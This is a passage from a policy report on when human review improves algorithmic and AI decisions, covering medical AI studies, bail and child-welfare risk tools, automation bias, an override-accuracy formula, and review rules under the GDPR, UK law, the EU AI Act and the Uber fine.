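Researchers have extended these comparisons from images to open-ended diagnosis by testing language models. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two senior doctors, using the records of 79 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Two other doctors graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Using only the information available when the patient arrived, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a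 very close one in 65.8 per cent of cases, and the doctors did so in 54.4 and 48.1 per cent. By the time of admission the gap had narrowed, with o1 at 79.7 per cent and the doctors at 75.9 and 68.4 per cent. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gives figures from the published study of 67 per cent for the model and 55 per cent for physicians.

Other studies also tested experts who could see the AI's answer. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025), 11 radiologists each assessed 100 cases, using brain scans taken without a contrast dye to predict whether the tumour would show up brightly with it. AI help raised their accuracy and cut their average time from 46 seconds to 31, but the AI alone was more accurate. In a trial published in 2024, 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4,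 an earlier OpenAI model. Sánchez reports that access made almost no difference to their scores, although GPT-4 alone did far better than either group.

In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), nine primary care doctors wrote plans for 200 invented patients, then revised them after seeing an AI recommendation. An automated grader, which the researchers had checked against doctors' ratings, judged whether each plan followed a standard medical reference.

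| Task | Experts alone | Experts with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged on old mammograms (Kelly and colleagues) | 43.7% | Only simulated | 54.1% |
| Diagnosis on arrival at hospital (Brodeur and colleagues) | 48.1% and 54.4% | Not tested | 65.8% |
| Predicting how a brain tumour will look with dye (Ruffle and colleagues) | 69.8% | 74.3% | 82.4% |
| Reasoning about written cases (Sánchez) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
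| Plans that follow medical guidance (Bergamaschi and colleagues) | 50.5% | 70.0% | Up to 84.6%, on other cases |

Doctors also diagnosed more accurately with AI in other tests. Medical Dialogues' *AI ECG Tool Detects Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors* reported that doctors who saw the risk score from EchoNext, a system that looks for structural heart disease in ECGs, were 69 per cent accurate, which was better than doctors without the score but worse than EchoNext alone. In the simulated consultations of *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors named the right diagnosis among their top three in 65 per cent of cases without AI and 75 per cent with it.

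So experts generally do better with AI than without it, and the Commission's premise depends on this. But an expert who checks the system's answer often does no better than the system alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone.

Some of these comparisons are rather unfair to the experts. To see how a tumour looks with dye, a radiologist would normally inject the dye. The doctors in Boston worked from written records and couldn't examine the patient. Emergency room decisions are also often about what to do next rather than the exact diagnosis. More than half of Bergamaschi and colleagues' cases came from hospital or specialist medicine, outside a primary care doctor's usual work. On the specialist cases, AI help raised the share of acceptable plans from 30.2 to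 60.4 per cent. The doctors also lost marks for leaving things out, even though busy doctors write short notes.

### The limits of "more accurate"

Nobody can say that a system is more accurate than a person without a right answer to compare them with. A court may later learn whether an offender committed another crime, but a sentence is also a punishment, and no later event will show that 18 months was correct rather than 24. In a custody case, the judge never finds out how the child would have fared with the other parent. An employer can record how long its recruits stay, but not whether it chose fairly among the applicants. The premise that AI is more accurate therefore doesn't apply to these decisions, although a single factual finding within them, such as a parent's income, can still be right or wrong.

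Even when the outcome can be measured, two equally accurate systems can disagree about the same person. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American college. Admissions officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random, so an applicant could get a better or worse score by luck. The officers' decisions hardly depended on which model's score they saw. If the college had admitted people by score alone, the choice of model would have decided whether some applicants got in, and the models' average accuracy would not have shown which was right about them.

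An average can also hide errors that fall on particular groups. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lending platform. The platform's model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers, whose loans were therefore relatively cheap. The model did not use race or gender, to comply with fair lending laws, but including them would have corrected the errors. As with Amazon's recruitment tool, a reviewer looking at one woman's file would not see the pattern. Kelly and colleagues looked for similar differences between groups in breast screening and found no systematic ones, though some groups had too few cancers for a firm conclusion.

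Accuracy measured in one place or year may not hold in another. When Kelly and colleagues tried their system at 12 London sites in 2023, without letting it affect anyone's care, it would at first have called back 11.3 per cent of women at one service and 12.3 per cent at the other, compared with 3.8 and 5.3 per cent for the first human readers. The researchers had set the system's threshold using older data, and had to change it after about two weeks. Sánchez describes a more serious failure in a sepsis prediction system that hospitals were already using. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, it ranked the patient who developed sepsis as riskier only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

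Automated decisions can become worse than human ones when conditions change, as happened in car lending. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025), a working paper, compared loans to similar borrowers just above and below the credit scores at which lenders switched from human to automated approval. Before COVID-19, the two methods performed about equally for these borrowers, who had fairly good credit. After the pandemic began, the automated loans defaulted more often. Khoei's explanation is that the models had learned from ordinary years, while human underwriters could anticipate layoffs and make smaller, shorter loans. Lenders could move some applications to human underwriters because they still employed them, but the shift was modest, since those underwriters were already busy and hiring more was slow.

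Finally, the outcome in the records may be a poor substitute for the one that matters. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs as a proxy for illness. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores than their health warranted, and an accuracy test based on costs would not have revealed the problem. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

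Milder versions of this problem affect some of the evidence above. A plan that follows medical guidance is not necessarily best for a patient with several illnesses. The car lender's equation was better at making profitable loans partly because it charged about 0.4 percentage points more interest, and borrowers might not consider this better for them. A reviewer who knows what the system predicts can at least ask whether that is the right thing to predict.

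### How the list has grown since 2021

All five types of decision existed by the time of the Commission's 2021 report. The car lender's equation was eight years old, and the ECG network had passed its first large test. A system for detecting diabetic eye disease had worked without a specialist checking its readings. Sánchez reports that in a trial of 900 people it found 87.2 per cent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of the others. But there was much less evidence from randomised trials of AI in ordinary care. MASAI enrolled its first women only in April 2021, and its final results came out in January 2026.

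Open-ended medical judgements are the newest addition to these decisions, and AI has improved at them quickly. Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview, an early version of o1, on five cases about how to treat a patient. Its median score was 86 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for GPT-4 and 34 per cent for doctors using their usual reference sources. On a much larger set of cases built by Bergamaschi and colleagues, Google's models scored from 71.6 per cent for the weakest tested to 83.1 per cent for the strongest, before web search was added.

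These additions complicate any attempt to write the accuracy premise into law. In 2021 a legislature listing the decisions that people shouldn't re-make without AI could reasonably have included some scans and credit scores and left treatment plans to doctors. That list would already be out of date. Decisions can also leave the list. Khoei's results suggest that a lender that trusted its model more than its underwriters would have had good reason to change its mind within months of the pandemic's start.

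## When a reviewer improves on the system

A reviewer can improve a system's results even if the system is more accurate than the reviewer. Suppose a lender's system gets 95 of every 100 decisions right, and an analyst deciding alone would get 85 right. If the two make different mistakes, the analyst may spot some of the system's five mistakes. But she will also disagree with some of its 95 correct decisions, so her review helps only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces.

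### The override condition

Let *a* be the share of the system's decisions that are correct, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. A share 1 − *a* of all decisions are wrong, so the reviewer puts right (1 − *a*)*c* of the total and spoils *as*. Accuracy after review is:

*a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *as*

This is higher than *a* only if *s* is below (1 − *a*)*c*/*a*. The table gives that limit for three systems and three reviewers.

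| System's accuracy | Reviewer corrects a quarter of errors | Half | Three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.3% | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| 95% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The limit falls quickly as accuracy rises, because correct decisions outnumber errors by four to one at 80 per cent accuracy and by 99 to one at 99 per cent. A reviewer who corrects half the errors and wrongly overturns 5 per cent of the correct decisions raises the accuracy of an 80 per cent system to 86 per cent. The same reviewer lowers a 95 per cent system to just under 93 per cent and a 99 per cent system to just under 95 per cent.

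A law requiring the reviewer to approve every decision would therefore improve one system and make two worse, even though the procedure would be the same for each. This supports the Australian Human Rights Commission's doubts about a single form of review. If an update made the weakest system more accurate, the law could start to do harm there too, even with the procedure unchanged.

When a decision has only two possible answers, the condition means that more than half of the reviewer's overrides must be right. A reviewer who overrides at random overrides right and wrong answers at the same rate, so she improves accuracy only if the system is wrong more than half the time. A reviewer who never overrides is wasteful but leaves accuracy unchanged. The condition doesn't apply to decisions such as prison sentences, where nobody can establish a right answer.

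### The same reviewer on appeal

People often have some idea whether a decision about them is wrong. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 95 per cent right, so 500 are wrong. People contest 500 of the 10,000, and 100 of those are wrong. The system is only 80 per cent accurate on the contested decisions, so a reviewer who catches half the errors can again overturn up to 12.5 per cent of the correct ones without lowering accuracy.

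| What the reviewer checks | Correct decisions she overturns | Errors corrected | Decisions spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 5% | 250 | 475 | −225 |
| The 500 contested | 5% | 50 | 20 | +30 |
| All 10,000 | 2% | 250 | 190 | +60 |
| The 500 contested | 2% | 50 | 8 | +42 |

The reviewer who spoils 5 per cent makes results worse when checking every decision but improves them when hearing only appeals. A more careful reviewer improves results in both roles, but checking every decision takes 20 times as much work as hearing appeals and yields 18 more correct decisions. However, appeals leave 400 errors uncorrected because nobody complained about them.

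The example assumes she is equally good at both jobs. Contested cases may be harder, which would raise *s*. But the people who bring them can supply evidence the system never had, which should raise *c*.

An organisation can't work out how many contested decisions were wrong from the share it reverses. In the second row of the table, 20 per cent of decisions are wrong but the reviewer reverses 14 per cent, and 20 of her 70 reversals are mistakes. Platforms reversed 30 per cent of contested moderation decisions under the Digital Services Act, but the true share of errors could likewise be higher or lower.

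### When one mistake is worse than the other

So far every error has counted the same. If correcting an error brings a benefit *B* and overturning a correct decision does harm *H*, review helps when (1 − *a*)*cB* is greater than *asH*.

Suppose missing a tumour is ten times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and a radiologist again catches half the system's errors. If she reviews scans the system cleared, and 99 per cent of them are clear, she can wrongly send back up to 5 per cent of the clear scans and still improve on the system. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the limit would be 0.5 per cent. If she reviews scans the system flagged, and 80 per cent of the flags are right, she can wrongly cancel only 1.25 per cent of the correct flags, compared with 12.5 per cent if the mistakes were equally bad. A hospital might therefore let one radiologist add a flag but require two to remove one.

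People may disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is. If a judge releases a defendant whom a risk tool would detain, the judge may have forecast poorly, or may consider needless detention a worse mistake than the tool's designers did. Only poor forecasting makes the decision less accurate.

### Judges and risk scores

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to separate the two. They studied 37,855 bail cases from 2016 to 2020 in a large American city, where a tool predicted whether each defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. The 62 judges overrode its recommendation in 18 per cent of cases, including more than half of those in which it recommended detention.

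The researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 83 of every 100 defendants, they compared those decisions with releasing the 83 with the lowest risk scores. A lenient judge who ranked defendants as the tool did would therefore perform the same as the tool.

Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers had to estimate it. Cases were assigned to judges roughly at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The behaviour of the defendants they released gives a good idea of how the detained defendants would have behaved.

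On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent could have done better by flipping a coin. The remaining 10 per cent did better, but a court couldn't easily reserve the power to override for them, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them.

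A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a different result. In randomly selected cases, the judge saw a risk tool's recommendation either to release the defendant without payment or to require cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that the recommendations did not make the judge more accurate. The judge disagreed with the tool in about 30 per cent of cases when its recommendation was hidden and about 25 per cent when it was shown. But the tool alone tended to do worse than the judge, largely because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble.

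These tools are not very accurate. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites an earlier review of six pretrial tools. Given two defendants, only one of whom went on to misbehave, the tools rated that one as riskier between 64 and 73 per cent of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that there is still little evidence on when judges' overrides help. So it would be unwise to assume that 90 per cent of reviewers everywhere do worse than the system they review.

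### When the system is the better judge

Evidence from other fields suggests why the two courts differed. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and found that people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In nearly all the experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much like a reviewer who approves decisions before they take effect.

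The shortfall averaged 0.23 standard deviations, although people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, a medium to large improvement. The average shortfall combines two opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

One team of researchers tested both situations with the same design. People tried to spot fake hotel reviews and to identify birds, either alone or with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate at each task. On hotel reviews, people were 55 per cent accurate alone and 69 per cent accurate with the AI, so for every 100 reviews they changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On birds, people were 81 per cent accurate alone and 90 per cent accurate with the AI, so they must have fixed at least 17 of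 the AI's 27 errors per 100 pictures, or 63 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, used AI agents to find experiments with generative AI and extract the results from 420 papers. The pattern was the same. People did 0.53 standard deviations better with AI than alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The second figure is less certain because it comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. The researchers also checked the agents' work by hand on only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two reviews hardly share any studies, so their agreement is good evidence that newer AI has not removed the problem.

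### Information the system lacks

A reviewer can add little to the system's forecast unless she has facts that the system lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish between useful facts that only the judge can see, such as signs of remorse, and noise, such as the judge's tiredness. Either can lead the judge to override the system, and she may not know which one did.

In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, better and worse judges overrode the tool about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but used other information differently. The worse judges put too much weight on details such as an out-of-state address. In a survey, they also gave more importance to race and other demographic factors, while the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money. The two groups didn't differ in years of experience, but the better judges were much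 less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The clearest example of useful private information comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing its child-welfare hotline workers a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decided whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. Some scores were wrong because the software sometimes recorded a zero where a family had a relevant history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen for 11,802 referrals.

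Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30 per cent of the others. Their suspicions were often justified. After investigating, the agency provided services in more than half of the cases whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. The tool marked the riskiest cases for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate one. Workers investigated 66 per cent of the cases it marked, and 57 per cent of those it marked by mistake. We can't use these figures directly in the override condition, because the right decision doesn't always follow from a correct score. For example, a worker might reasonably leave a high-scoring family alone if someone had investigated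 it the month before.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they could still open the original records, had time to do so, and had learned the job before the tool arrived. Someone who has only ever worked with the score might not notice that the records contradict it.

More recently, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a similar tool in another American county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports to investigate. The teams could consult the tool's score for a random selection of families in a sample of 4,681. Injury-related hospital admissions fell by 21 per cent among children whose teams had access to the score, even though the teams investigated the same share of reports overall.

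The reviewers didn't simply investigate children with high scores. Their notes suggest that having the family's history in a single number left them more time to discuss what had recently changed at home, which the tool had no data on. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases.

The teams' disagreements with the tool also look sensible. Some children had the top score of 20 but their team decided not to investigate. These children later suffered almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average if the team hadn't seen the score, but only 0.1 more if it had.

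It is less certain that the teams did better than the tool would have done alone. The law did not allow the researchers to let the tool decide, so they estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the tool, the teams prevented slightly more harm, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

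These results make one well-known criticism of human oversight seem too sweeping. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that, according to the vast majority of research, people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. The criticism also concerns people who judge an output as the algorithm produces it, so it doesn't tell us much about appeals, in which the affected person can bring new facts. Green's remedy is more persuasive. It would require an agency to produce evidence that its oversight works before adopting an algorithm.

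### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias mainly reduces *c*, the share of errors that reviewers correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe two forms: omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system didn't raise an alarm, and commission errors, in which people act on a false alarm despite evidence against it. Complex tasks and time pressure make both more likely. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, raises *s* by leading people who have seen a system make mistakes to ignore it even when it is more accurate than they are.

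Radiologists can trust AI too little as well as too much. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to diagnose patients from chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had only the X-ray but was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined judgement of five senior specialists, since many chest conditions have no definitive test.

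Clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 per cent, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. The radiologists moved their answers towards the AI's predictions but did not improve on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain.

The researchers attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion, and they treated the prediction as independent evidence. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and the AI reports a 60 per cent chance of disease. Both judgments may be based on the same shadow, and a radiologist who treats them as independent would then count it twice.

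A warning not to rely too much on AI might have made these radiologists worse. Agarwal and colleagues found that, unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's assessment with their own properly, it is usually better to give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist without AI. Similarly, in the *AutoAnalysis* results, people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task, though the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

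A reviewer can divide the work like this and keep the power to change a decision. With the refused car loan, for example, an analyst who sees that the income was misread could correct it and let the system recalculate the risk, instead of substituting her own forecast of whether the applicant will repay.

Reviewers may also agree with a system to protect themselves. Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright suggests that judges expected less blame for a mistake if they had followed a recommendation. McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?* that adding a recommendation changed decisions even when the risk prediction stayed the same.

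Holding reviewers to account doesn't necessarily solve this. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which accountability reduced automation bias. But Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, with little change in misconduct. The judges' decisions returned to normal soon after the vote. Public pressure seems to have made them more cautious without making them better at predicting misconduct.

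### Time, feedback and testing

Reviewers need time to look beyond the system's answer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier concentrating on borderline marks or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to mark too generously. The workshops were small and explored how people experienced the task, so they don't show which approach catches the most errors.

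Extra time won't help a reviewer who doesn't know how to use the system's answer. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment had no time limit and spent nearly three minutes on each patient, but the AI's predictions didn't improve their average accuracy.

Feedback could teach reviewers which overrides are worth making, but it is often one-sided. A bail judge may hear that a released defendant has committed a crime, but never learns that a detained defendant would not have committed one. A single dramatic case can also mislead reviewers. In Angelova and colleagues' study, the worse judges became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

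A regular tally of good and bad overrides would probably be more useful. A bank could provide one for blocked card payments, but an employer couldn't for rejected job applicants. The studies above don't test whether such a tally would improve decisions, so the case for it is weaker than the case for giving reviewers better information.

To know whether review helps, an organisation has to measure both *c* and *s*. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to check human oversight. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that staff have heard about automation bias and have a stop button. A practical test would have staff monitor a system for a while to see whether they notice bad outputs and override them accurately.

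Only the practical test could supply the numbers for the override condition. It would have to include plenty of correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. Langer and colleagues warn that such tests are expensive, that their results may not carry over from one setting to another, and that they might need repeating whenever the system or the staff change. A large bank could manage such testing more easily than a small lender.

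### Reviewers who use a second AI system

If people do some tasks badly without AI, a reviewer may need AI too. One option is to run a second system on the same cases and have a person review only those where the two systems disagree.

Suppose both systems are 95 per cent accurate, each decision has two possible answers, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 950 of every 10,000 decisions, and each will be right in half of those. A reviewer who sees only the disagreements improves the results as long as *c* is greater than *s*. The reviewer who corrects half the errors and spoils 5 per cent of the correct decisions would fix about 238 decisions and spoil about 24, whereas she made the results worse when she checked all 10,000. Only the 25 errors that both systems make would never reach her.

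Independent errors are a generous assumption, because developers may train different systems on similar data. Suppose the second system repeats 400 of the first one's 500 errors. The two then disagree on only 200 decisions, and even a perfect reviewer could correct no more than 100 of the 500 errors. When Vaccaro and colleagues used a second AI agent to audit their own AI agents, they chose a model from a different family, but they acknowledge that such models may still make similar errors.

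A reviewer who sees two systems agree may also count the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did. If both systems relied on the wrong income figure for the car loan, their agreement wouldn't make the refusal any more likely to be right.

Whether this still counts as human review depends on what the person does. Suppose the second system highlights the line in the applicant's bank statement that contradicts the recorded income. The analyst opens the statement, reads the line and corrects the figure. She has still reviewed the decision, using the system as a search tool.

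Now suppose the second system reports only that the refusal is 93 per cent likely to be correct, and the analyst agrees because she can't assess the claim. If she would have agreed with whatever the system reported, the system is really the reviewer. The result may be more accurate than her unaided judgement, but it would be misleading to tell the applicant that a person had reviewed her case.

Many cases fall in between. A cardiologist, for example, may be able to check an AI's reading of a heart tracing only by ordering an ultrasound. Her review is human as long as she can choose to order one and act on the result. A law that banned reviewers from using AI would leave her with less information than the system she was reviewing, while one that required only a person's signature would let the analyst approve the 93 per cent figure without looking further.

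The same distinction applies when software chooses which cases people review and software alone reviews the rest. This may be a good use of limited staff, but someone whose case wasn't sent to a person because both systems gave the same result has not had human review, and would still need a way to ask for it.

### Review for reasons other than accuracy

Accuracy is only one purpose of review. Even if the override condition fails, a reviewer can still explain a refusal, take responsibility for it or hear the applicant.

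A reviewer can also affect how fairly a system treats different groups. Grimon and Mills estimated that relying on the child-protection tool alone would have led to more Hispanic and low-income children being investigated than the teams' decisions did, without a greater reduction in harm to those groups. An agency might reasonably prefer the teams for that reason, even though it can't be sure that they protect children better overall.

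A legislature that wants review for these other reasons can limit the loss of accuracy by restricting what reviewers may change. A lender could let any trained employee hear an applicant's account, explain the refusal and correct the facts, but require a senior analyst's approval to override the system's forecast. Allegheny County had a similar rule about supervisors, but hotline workers still declined to investigate about a third of the cases the tool had marked as mandatory.

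## How existing laws set the requirement

Legislators who require human review must decide what reviewers may change, when they step in and whose cases they see, or leave those choices to others. The table compares eight requirements from Europe, Canada and California on the seven choices that make up a form of review. "Open" means the text doesn't settle the point, so an organisation, a regulator or a court has to.

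| Requirement | Purpose | Trigger | Timing | Reviewer | Information | Power | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 22; UK Articles 22A to 22D | Let the person object | Request, after a solely automated decision | Usually afterwards | Someone acting for the organisation | The person's own account | Open | Open |
| UK law enforcement, where the usual rights don't apply | Replace those rights | Every such decision | Afterwards, as soon as practicable | Open | Open | Reconsider the decision | Open |
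| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Reduce risks to health, safety and rights | Use of the system | During use | Someone trained and competent | Enough to interpret the output | Override or stop | Open |
| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification | Confirm a match | Every match someone wants to act on | Before anyone acts | Two trained, competent people | Open | Block the action | Is the match right? |
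| Canada's directive, Levels III and IV | Open | Every decision | Before it takes effect | An official | Open | Make the decision | Open |
| EU Platform Work Directive, suspensions | Open | Every suspension or termination | Before it takes effect | A person | Open | Make the decision | Open |
| EU Platform Work Directive, review | Answer a challenge | Request | Reply within two weeks | The platform | Open | Correct or compensate | Did it infringe the worker's rights? |
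| California privacy rules | Decide an appeal | Request | Afterwards | Someone who can interpret the output | The person's evidence | Change the decision | Open |

The general EU and UK rules share a row because the review that follows an automated decision is nearly the same under both. The rules differ mainly in when an organisation may automate a decision.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Europe's data protection authorities read Article 22's restriction on solely automated decisions as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The exceptions, as in the *SCHUFA* case, are contractual necessity, authorisation by law and explicit consent.

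A human can step in before or after a decision. Article 22 does not apply if a person is meaningfully involved before the decision, although the authorities' guidance warns that a token review is not enough. If nobody is involved and the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the affected person has the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a lender that can rely on the contract exception may have a person approve each decision before it takes effect, or automate the decision and have a person reconsider it if the applicant asks. The applicant has no say in which the lender chooses. When a statute authorises the automation, Article 22 requires only suitable safeguards, which need not include a human reviewer.

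Someone who contests a decision also needs to know how the organisation reached it. In February 2025 the CJEU held that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. According to Rijo, an organisation that considers the explanation a trade secret must put that claim to a regulator or court, rather than refuse to answer as SCHUFA did with OQ. The ruling gives the affected person more information for contesting the decision, but does not specify what the reviewer must examine.

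### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly because no person was involved at the first of those two points. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers whom they flagged for possible fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection regulators. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation.

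*Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in Uber's decision-making process. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* quotes an Uber spokesperson who called the fine disproportionate and said the company's policies include human reviews. Uber has appealed, and as of October 2026 no court had given a final ruling.

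Both descriptions of Uber's process could be accurate, because a company may review suspensions when drivers complain but have nobody involved when it imposes them. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should "first" have reviewed these decisions, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). On that view, restoring an account on Monday doesn't make up for suspending it automatically on Friday, because the driver has already lost a weekend's income.

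The facts also include two kinds of decision that call for human review at different times. Low ratings build up over weeks, so Uber could easily have had an employee review them before it deactivated a driver. If a driver's account is being used for fraud, waiting for an employee may let the fraud continue. Article 22 treats the two alike unless one of its exceptions applies.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

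In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite part of Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) includes the Commission's explanation. The new wording would have presented solely automated decisions as legal under certain conditions. It would also have made clear that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have taken the decision.

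That second change would have mattered to a lender that employs underwriters. At present, someone can argue that the lender's automated refusals are unnecessary because its underwriters could decide the applications. The proposal would have removed that argument but kept the applicant's right to human intervention afterwards. It therefore concerned how many decisions are first made without a person, and would not have changed the form of review.

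The change has lost support. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), from a network of digital-rights groups, reported in March that a first compromise among member states had dropped it. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reported that a June draft by two European Parliament committees largely kept the existing safeguards on automated decisions.

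Member states agreed their negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They can't begin talks with the Parliament until it adopts its own position, which should happen in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Until the institutions agree on an amendment, Article 22 applies as it has since 2018.

### The UK's change of default

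The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it on 5 February 2026 with Articles 22A to 22D of its own version of the GDPR. An organisation may now leave most significant decisions to software without first finding an exception, but it must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The law still generally restricts decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

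A lender in France therefore has to justify automating its refusals, whereas one in Britain usually doesn't. But in both countries, a refused applicant can ask for a person to review the decision.

Police and other law enforcement bodies follow separate rules in the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which Parliament amended at the same time. These rules cover only decisions that adversely affect the person. By default, the person can again request a review, but telling a suspect that software has picked him out could ruin an investigation. An authority can therefore withhold the usual information and rights for listed reasons, such as preventing crime or protecting national security. If it does so, it must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

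A suspect who can't complain gets a review without asking for one. The review is probably weaker, because he can't tell the reviewer, for example, that he was abroad on the day in question. Nobody outside the authority is likely to notice if it is careless. But review on request would be useless to someone who doesn't know there is anything to contest.

The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement" and requires anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful to consider how far profiling determined the result. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations specifying cases that do or don't count as meaningful involvement. They can also add to the safeguards. These powers let the government adapt the law to new systems, but it could also use them to accept fairly superficial involvement as meaningful.

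The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), issued draft guidance on automated decision-making on 31 March 2026, and the consultation ended on 29 May. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO's draft impact assessment, says that a revised assessment will accompany the final guidance. The draft guidance therefore shows the regulator's current thinking but may still change.

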